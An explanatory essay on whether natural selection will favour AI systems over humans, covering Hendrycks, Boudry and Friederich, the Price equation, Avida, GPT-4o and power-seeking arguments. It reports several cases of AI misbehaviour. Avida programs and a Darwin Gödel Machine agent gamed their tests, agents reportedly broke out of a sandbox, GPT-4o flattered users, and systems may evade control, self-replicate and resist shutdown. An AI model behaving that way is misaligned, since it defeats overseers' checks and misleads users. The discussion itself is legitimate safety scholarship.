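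Hendrycks's objections show that people cannot assume AI systems will be kind to them by nature, but not that the systems will be hostile, because helpful behaviour can also be produced in ways other than evolution without human direction. His proposals include an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain any system that seeks too much power.

### Are AI systems fitter than people?

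Hendrycks expects AI systems to become fitter than humans, "often vastly so". He compares the two in speed, learning, cooperation and reproduction. Microprocessors switch at least a million times faster than neurons fire. If a mind could think a million times faster, it would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider its reply for each second of a conversation. It could read every book on a subject in hours. People can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems might maintain millions. A program can quickly copy itself exactly, while humans need nine months and about 20 years to produce an adult who shares half of each parent's genes.

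Most of these comparisons concern ability rather than fitness, and even a very capable system has no descendants if nobody copies it. The speed figure is also misleading. A large language model carries out billions of operations for every word it writes, so faster switching does not mean equally faster thinking.

Of the ways to compare machines with humans, reproduction bears most directly on fitness, and machines have a real advantage because they can be copied almost instantly. But a new copy needs a computer to run on, and people currently build the computers and pay for the power. Once the available hardware is in use, further growth in the number of copies depends on factories making more computers.

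A further difficulty with Hendrycks's argument is that it treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI over humans. When a firm replaces a clerk with a program, there is one more copy of the program, but the clerk who loses her job does not necessarily have fewer children.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of evolutionary theory outside biology with an equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970. It contains nothing about genes. In words, the change in the average amount of a trait has two parts. One comes from individuals with more of the trait leaving more copies, or fewer. The other comes from copies differing from their originals. In symbols:

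Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

In this equation, z is the amount of the trait in an individual and w is the number of copies that individual leaves. A bar over a letter means an average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its copies. E means the average over all individuals. Because w counts the copies an individual actually leaves, the covariance includes luck as well as fitness.

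Suppose that two lineages of AI systems share a market, and one has a troublesome trait, such as willingness to deceive customers. At each release cycle it grows 5 per cent more than its rival. If it starts with 1 per cent of the market, its share relative to the rival's is 1 to 99, and this ratio is multiplied by 1.05 every cycle. The lineages are level after n cycles when

1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

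At four releases a year, 94 cycles would take more than 23 years. At one release a week, they would take less than two.

The Price equation describes the same process one step at a time. Let z be 1 for a system with the trait and 0 for a system without it, and let p be the share of systems that have it. If copies always inherit the trait unchanged, Δz is zero and only the covariance matters:

Δp = 0.05p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.05p)

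The lineage gains about 0.05 percentage points of market share in the first cycle and about 1.2 points a cycle when it holds half the market. A trait that later spreads quickly may therefore attract little notice at first.

If buyers or regulators penalise the trait enough to cut the lineage's growth by more than 5 percentage points per cycle, the covariance becomes negative and the trait declines. With a penalty of 8 points, the lineage would grow 3 per cent less than its rival and fall from half the market to 1 per cent in about 151 cycles. Engineers could achieve a similar result through the other part of the equation. If they removed the trait from one in twenty copies at each release, the lineage's 5 per cent advantage would no longer be enough to spread it.

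Hendrycks writes that selection is assured under basic conditions, so the remaining question is how intense it will be. But which traits selection will favour is also an open question. The Price equation holds for any population, including one in which selection steadily favours honesty, so it cannot show that selfish systems will win. His argument depends on whether selfish traits help systems spread despite everything people do to punish or remove systems that have them.

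### What a small market selected

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this kind of question experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Each of their markets contained 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. An agent earned 100 units for any answer. If it went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that received a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

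In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second. Nobody told the agents about the payments or the threat of bankruptcy, and they had no memory, so they could not have planned their response.

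In another version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewording tended to make prompts more careful, an effect that would belong to the second part of the Price equation. In the market that charged for text, selection lowered accuracy despite any such tendency.

These results support both sides. The payment rule determined the direction of selection, as Hendrycks's critics would expect. But inaccuracy also spread, although nobody had paid for it, because the model did sums better when it wrote out more steps, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. A market could spread a more dangerous trait in the same way if it accompanied something buyers wanted. The experiment did not test whether deception or resistance to control would spread this way, and it used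 only one model on one simple task.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a formal model in April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and said he did not understand why Hendrycks found a verbal argument so convincing. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, so Cowen wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion.

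He suggested two ways people might influence which AI systems spread. People will copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least in the early days, so selection should favour pleasing systems. People can also use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's rewards to results. If AI systems don't mind risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If they do mind risk, they will put in too little effort but still do a fair amount of work. If they stop working altogether, people may stop investing in them, which would also affect which systems spread.

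Both points belong in a model, though neither guarantees a good result. Hendrycks had already argued that selecting systems that please people could produce flattery, and a contract can reward only results that someone can check. Cowen's main complaint still holds, because a verbal argument cannot show whether the advantages of selfishness outweigh the penalties. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model of humans and AI evolving together, but they acknowledge that several of its parameters are hard to estimate.

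### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, evolvable AI means systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper treats existing techniques, such as evolutionary searches for better prompts and agents that deploy themselves, as steps in that direction.

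Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's central distinction is between controlled breeding, in which people set the standard of success and decide which systems reproduce, and uncontrolled selection, in which systems spread through open environments without human approval. They expect uncontrolled selection to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems. Hendrycks's scenario starts with people choosing products and ends with AI systems evolving beyond human control, so the distinction helps identify when the scenario becomes most dangerous.

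They also give reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than living things. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge, but a copy of an AI model can inherit everything its predecessor learned in training. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such systems could improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

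Useful parts may also pass between unrelated lineages. Bacteria, for example, take up genes for antibiotic resistance that other bacteria have evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that a language model might similarly work out which functions it needed to survive and copy itself, then find suitable code and add it to itself. A lineage could then gain an ability that none of its ancestors had. These mechanisms speed up evolution, but they don't determine whether it produces helpful or harmful systems. People can use them too, for example to copy a safety improvement into many models.

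A machine could be dangerous without human-level intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no mind, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. This assumes that the system keeps growing. A program that filled thousands of computers would do serious harm, but it would threaten human survival only if people failed to contain it before it took over essential resources.

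The three researchers are more certain that AI development will use evolution than about what will result. Steels said AI development would inevitably draw on the power of evolution. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI may replace or at least dominate humans if people fail to act. He and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution, such as the change from single-celled to multicellular life, and the PNAS paper suggests that AI might bring another. Open Forum points out that the trends it cites, including growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition.

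### Parasites in Tierra and Avida

Biologists have studied uncontrolled selection among computer programs for more than three decades. The computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves from machine to machine but did not evolve, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray prevented the programs from overwriting each other's private memory but gave them no task to perform, so the only selective pressure was to copy quickly.

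Programs became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with about 45 soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran those of their neighbours instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how some programs then became immune to the parasites, others became hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites, and groups of programs later cooperated to reproduce. Ray had not written any of these strategies into the system.

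In 1992 the physicist Christoph Adami went to the California Institute of Technology, where he discovered Ray's work. He told *Digital Evolution* that Tierra was "a proof of concept", and that he wanted a system on which he could run controlled experiments, much as Lenski did with bacteria. The result was Avida. As *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains, Avida's programs replicate, inherit variations and compete for memory and processing time. Researchers can also reward them for performing particular operations.

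Whether complexity evolves depends heavily on what the researchers reward. In a 2003 study by Lenski and colleagues, a complex logical operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the complex operation was rewarded. Arms races can also drive complexity. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes experiments in which parasites could infect hosts that performed some of the same operations as they did. Hosts escaped by evolving different and often harder operations, and the parasites then evolved to perform those too. These hosts became more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

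Tierra and Avida are good evidence that copying, variation and scarcity can produce exploitation without intelligence or intent, but much weaker evidence that AI will outcompete humanity. The programs competed with each other for resources that the researchers had made scarce, and nobody depended on those resources to live. The parasites also needed their hosts, so they could not replace them entirely. None of the programs could run outside its simulated computer.

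### Why imperfect containment selects for evasion

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave any resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides do the same with insects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that controls on AI reproduction would have this effect too, so that any imperfect control would select most strongly for the ability to escape it.

Imagine a million unauthorised copies of AI systems, 100 of which are good at hiding. A security sweep deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones survive, so the hidden share rises from 0.01 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions, another such sweep raises the hidden share to about 96 per cent.

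But if the defenders repeat the sweep before the survivors can multiply, only about 26 copies remain, and several more sweeps would probably remove them all. An imperfect defence can therefore succeed if it deletes copies faster than they spread. Evasion evolves only if some systems can already evade a little and their copies inherit that ability. Smallpox is an encouraging case, because vaccination campaigns eradicated it before the virus evolved a way round the vaccine. However, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that it is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated.

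*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes a closer parallel in Avida. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, which made them appear harmless.

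Ofria then changed the test inputs to resemble those in the main environment. Some programs evolved to randomly skip the operations that sped up copying, so a proportion of them still passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that became faster than its ancestors. Very simple programs had evolved to pass two versions of a test without understanding either. Continuous monitoring did stop them, but in a system where Ofria could observe and delete every program. Nobody has that much control over software on the open internet.

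The comparison with controlled breeding has a related weakness. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which do not help them escape, whereas AI developers select for greater cognitive ability. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argue that this makes AI systems better able to deceive people and evade control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of increasingly complex systems must judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. Over a million uses, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures. They also invoke the precautionary principle, that people should not wait for scientific certainty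 before acting against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle may justify early regulation, but it is not evidence that the danger is close.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled selection would be dangerous, but he compares present-day AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. A regulator would need a way to tell when that comparison no longer holds. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore ask for measurable thresholds and for risk assessments that examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

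## The reply that people control which AI systems spread

Boudry's comparison of AI systems with domesticated animals comes from *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that this determines which traits will spread. Wild animals and pet dogs both meet the conditions, but fighting for food may help a wild animal leave more offspring, whereas people are likely to put down a pet dog that fights them for food.

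In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and natural selection on the grounds that it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they object that he changes definitions partway through his argument. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts selfishness from what selection has produced in wild animals, which nobody bred.

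### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

To explain why the difference matters, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He proposed plotting populations in a "Darwinian space", a graph in which each axis measures one feature of how a population evolves. The axes might measure how closely offspring resemble their parents, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck.

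Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of natural selection, the kind that can produce an eye through many small improvements. Other cases are marginal, such as empires, because some do better than others but they don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich place AI some distance from the paradigm cases of natural selection. Engineers can redesign large parts of a system at once, and they borrow ideas from rival companies, so AI lineages tangle together instead of branching like a family tree. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. This is one of their weaker points because, as they acknowledge, bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and natural selection still acts strongly on bacteria.

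Boudry and Friederich consider a different axis most important, one that runs from blind selection to selection by someone who can foresee the results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used Darwinian spaces to describe how human culture became less Darwinian as people began to plan their laws, languages and music. Boudry and Friederich expect the same of AI. As intelligent agents direct more of its development, there is less reason to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

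### Control over reproduction

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the standard. For example, OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5 and chose when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and then copying itself with slight variations.

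Breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient, but they have made some breeds aggressive. As Boudry and Friederich say, domestication therefore doesn't guarantee safety. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language version of the argument, adds that domestication has never fully removed an animal's instinct to preserve itself. Cattle still kick when distressed, and dogs resist going to the vet. But those instincts came from natural selection long before people bred animals. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Boudry thinks their developers have less to undo.

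### What breeding for tameness achieved

The best-known attempt to breed a wild temperament out of an animal began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). They started with 30 males and 100 females from commercial fur farms. In each generation, the researchers offered the cubs food while trying to stroke them, and scored their reactions. They bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would be genetic.

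By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the cubs belonged to what the researchers called the elite, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and to 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s. The researchers bred another line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

A standard formula in genetics, the breeder's equation, predicts how fast such a change will happen:

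R = h²S

S is the difference between the average score of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in scores that parents reliably pass on. If foxes average 3 out of 10 for tameness, the chosen parents average 6, and heritability is one third, the cubs will average about 4. If the test measures tameness poorly, more of the variation in scores is noise, so heritability falls and breeding works more slowly.

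Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces a set of traits common in domestic animals. Lord, Larson and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence of friendly and spotted foxes there long before 1959. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from the tame ones in Siberia.

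The critics mainly dispute the experiment's starting point and the by-products of selection. Their objections don't undermine the finding that matters most for AI, which is that people who control reproduction can change temperament within decades through severe selection. But Belyaev's team selected for tameness above all else. An AI company wants its systems to be capable, fast and cheap as well as well behaved, and the more traits breeders select for at once, the more slowly each usually improves. The company also has to measure good behaviour in systems that may recognise when they are being tested.

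### Competition that made products safer

Commercial pressure might still push developers to breed dangerous systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safe under such pressure. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers wanted safe flights, engineers improved their methods and governments set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

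These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that competition makes it safer. Boudry himself attributes much of the improvement in nuclear safety to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. Aviation also has counterexamples. Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing updated its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and two crashes of the resulting 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane. They could act because a crash is impossible to overlook and investigators can usually find its cause, whereas a chatbot might slightly worsen the judgement of millions of people without anyone noticing.

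Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI has far more uses than a reactor. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI regulators would have to anticipate many kinds of harm. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why this should favour selfish systems, since a product with many uses will also face many tests and safety requirements. Boudry makes a similar point about rivalry between states, arguing that even a hostile government has no use for weapons that might turn on it. Governments don't want such weapons, but neither did Hendrycks's commanders, who accepted the risk because they feared losing a war more.

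### Many breeders with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered the domestication argument in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replied to their objections. In July, *PNAS* published a shorter version of his reply as a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", with the three researchers' response.

One objection is that nobody controls the breeding overall. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, and the three researchers think this is more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that domestication has normally worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without meaning to change the breed. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits,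 which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

Diversity is less reassuring if a single dangerous lineage could do great harm. It also depends on the breeders wanting different things. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, a shared payment rule quickly reduced diversity. When agents paid for every fragment of text, all the survivors descended from one of the 20 founders in eight of ten runs. This never happened in the ten runs where the researchers removed agents at random. If most AI customers want low prices and pleasant answers, thousands of separate buyers may act much like one breeder.

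The three researchers also argue that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may breed for docility, but a social media platform may favour models that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour models that get past filters. Boudry accepts that this could do social harm. He compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as possible, and says that in both cases the harm comes from human aims such as profit, not from blind evolution.

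### Whether users chose GPT-4o or it exploited them

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a real case of selection by users. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the version in ChatGPT, its chatbot, and the model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and users who tried it seemed to like it.

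In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested. Some preferred its style for creative work, and others said they had lost a friend or a source of support. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, and it then made GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Most users didn't pay and so couldn't select it, which means that percentage understates the demand among those who could. By then several families had sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

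These events support Boudry's claim that people control which AI systems spread. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and later retired GPT-4o, even though people loved it. The model could not prevent either decision. Legal liability also gave the company a reason to select against harmful behaviour, as it had for airlines.

The tobacco comparison fits less well, because cigarette makers set out to make their product addictive, whereas OpenAI doesn't appear to have wanted the flattery that its April update produced. People rated one answer at a time, and training on millions of these ratings gave the model a trait that few of them would have requested. Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to. The process still depends on human choices, but those choices reflect only what people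 like at the moment, which may differ from what they would want if they knew the consequences.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry thinks such talk adds nothing, since one could equally say that poodles' genes manipulate people into finding poodles cute. One way to separate choice from exploitation is to ask whether people would still want the trait once they understood its effects. A novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose probably would, but someone whose false beliefs the model had confirmed might not. By this test, some users chose the trait and others were exploited by it, but the number in each group can't be determined from the company's usage figures.

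GPT-4o's retirement did not necessarily end the trait, because a trait can spread through a lineage even after the model that made it popular is gone. OpenAI had made GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, warmer in response to complaints, though it said that this had not made GPT-5 more sycophantic.

The case is also relevant to an argument by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler independently reached conclusions similar to Boudry's, and Boudry quotes Drexler's essay on AI and evolution in *What Does AI Want?*. Drexler argues that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He also points out that an AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual for selection to make selfish.

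The April update fits Drexler's description because OpenAI was adjusting a training procedure. The August protests fit it less well because they determined whether a whole model would stay in service. But GPT-4o did not organise the protests, and keeping one model in service once is far from the many generations of competition that produced animal instincts.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that AI developers, unlike farmers, select for cognitive ability and so narrow the cognitive gap that lets people keep control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass any grandmaster, but are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

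The chess example shows that a system can become much better at something without becoming harder to control, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can write software, use the internet and reason about the people supervising them. A commenter on Boudry's essay cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents need not have wanted to dominate anyone to do this. OpenAI had controlled their development, so controlling which systems get copied is evidently not enough to control what each one does.

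### Judging systems by their behaviour

Boudry agrees with the July response by Müller and colleagues that people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, but he denies that this is new. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He and Friederich had already acknowledged that breeding without this knowledge can go wrong, citing potatoes that turned poisonous.

One such potato was the Lenape, which American breeders released in the 1960s because it made excellent crisps. The US Department of Agriculture withdrew it in 1970 because it contained high levels of natural toxins. The breeders had selected for visible qualities and missed the toxins, which they couldn't see. But the toxins were easy to measure once someone looked for them, and the potatoes did not behave differently in the laboratory than outside it.

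Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI system that understands how people select it will hide its selfishness to survive. They reply that this is close to circular, because the system would already have to be selfish to have anything to hide. Ofria's experiment in Avida is a partial counterexample, because his programs evolved to look harmless in tests although they had no intentions to hide. Boudry and Friederich also reply that selection could build up deception gradually only if it continued for many generations without provoking an effective response. This reply fits the experiment better, because Ofria noticed the problem and eventually solved it.

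The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems already deceive people. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text when the situation resembles a story in which a character would deceive, and that calling this "deception" wrongly attributes interests to them. He adds that companies retrain their models when they find such behaviour, so deception currently reduces a system's chances of spreading. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. This is a fair reply on whether AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show that natural selection is the source of the danger.

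### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine bred or wild?

The clearest disagreement over a particular system is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Sakana AI built it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, according to the company's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after a hypothetical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests the results.

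*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round the program picks an agent from the archive, and a language model proposes a change to that agent's code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works. The paper reports that this process raised the best agent's score on a test of fixing real software bugs from 20 to 50 per cent.

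Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the system as a sign that AI development is moving towards open-ended evolution. Boudry classifies it as breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have descendants, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. His classification is correct if the standard is who controls reproduction.

However, the breeding went wrong in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They were trying to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools, and they detected such claims using markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers controlled every copy and had chosen the test, but selection still rewarded an agent for defeating the test.

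Newer work gives people less control over the test as well. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the test evolves together with the agent. Alex Iacob, the doctoral student who led the work, explained that an agent can only become as good as the test that scores it, so a fixed test eventually holds it back. His team therefore makes the test harder as the agent improves. People still start the process and can stop it, but they no longer fix the standard of success in advance. In domestication, people normally control both which individuals reproduce and what counts as a good one. Researchers can evidently give up part of the second kind of control while keeping the first.

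Boudry and Friederich argue that even if advanced AI systems planned their own evolution, the selection would not be blind, because the systems would use foresight. This defends their criticism of Hendrycks but is not very reassuring, since people could lose control to machines that design their successors as easily as to machines that evolve. Friederich is now less worried about evolution but still worries about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Boudry says that reading Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

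### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control how AI systems reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that if highly intelligent systems competed and copied themselves without supervision for many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape, by accident or through deliberate release. He accepts that they would be hard to eliminate, since attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal.

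Müller and colleagues make a concession too. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but they acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Their claim is that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Rana and Singh propose checking for that by looking for five properties in an AI system and the software around it:

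- It can create new copies of itself.
- Copies keep changes to their instructions, memory or code.
- Something produces new variations, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some variants do better than others, for example by earning more money or avoiding removal.
- The system has access to the outside world, such as cloud computers or robots.

A company could use this list before an escape, when it would still be able to remove one of the properties.

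AI systems that escaped human control would not immediately lose the traits people had bred into them. A reader of Boudry's first reply pointed out that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than like wolves, because they inherit the traits earlier breeders selected. How long such traits would protect people depends on how quickly the systems changed, and AI generations can be far shorter than dog generations.

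The two sides differ most about how much damage escaped systems would do. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the others. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a fungus that infects amphibians has probably wiped out dozens of species, partly because it can live on many host species and so survives the loss of any one of them. A parasite that needs its host can do only so much harm before it dies out too, and escaped AI systems would face a similar limit for as long as they needed people to maintain power stations and computers.

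Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm done by giving up useful technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because people burned fossil fuels instead. But he allows an exception when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

In practice, their positions on self-replicating agents are therefore similar. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would be hard to achieve for models whose weights companies have already published, because nobody can recall every copy.

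## The argument that capable machines will seek power whatever their goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a capable system will usually achieve more of whatever it aims at if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. He expected advanced systems to show these tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Selection can make machines selfish only if many systems compete to be copied over many generations, but Omohundro's argument applies even to a single system that is never copied.

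Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, an idea he called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Survival is an example of an instrumental goal because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

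Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach, and its intelligence would not make it give up that goal. Bostrom accepted that such a machine might place no value on its own survival, but it would still have a reason to survive if doing so let it count more sand.

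In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the most extreme conclusion, that a superintelligence would drive humanity extinct as a side effect of pursuing its goals. They argue that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence could achieve almost any such goal more fully by using the matter and energy people need to live. Their argument depends heavily on the words "almost any", which several researchers have tried to make precise.

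### A choice between two doors

Imagine a robot that must choose between two doors. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor and can settle in either of two rooms, A or B. Suppose its goal gives the three possible endings 1, 2 and 3 points, but nobody knows which ending gets which score. There are six possibilities:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Better door |
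|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |

The right door is better for four of the six goals, although none of them includes survival. If it led to nine rooms instead of two, it would be better for nine goals in ten.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

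Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

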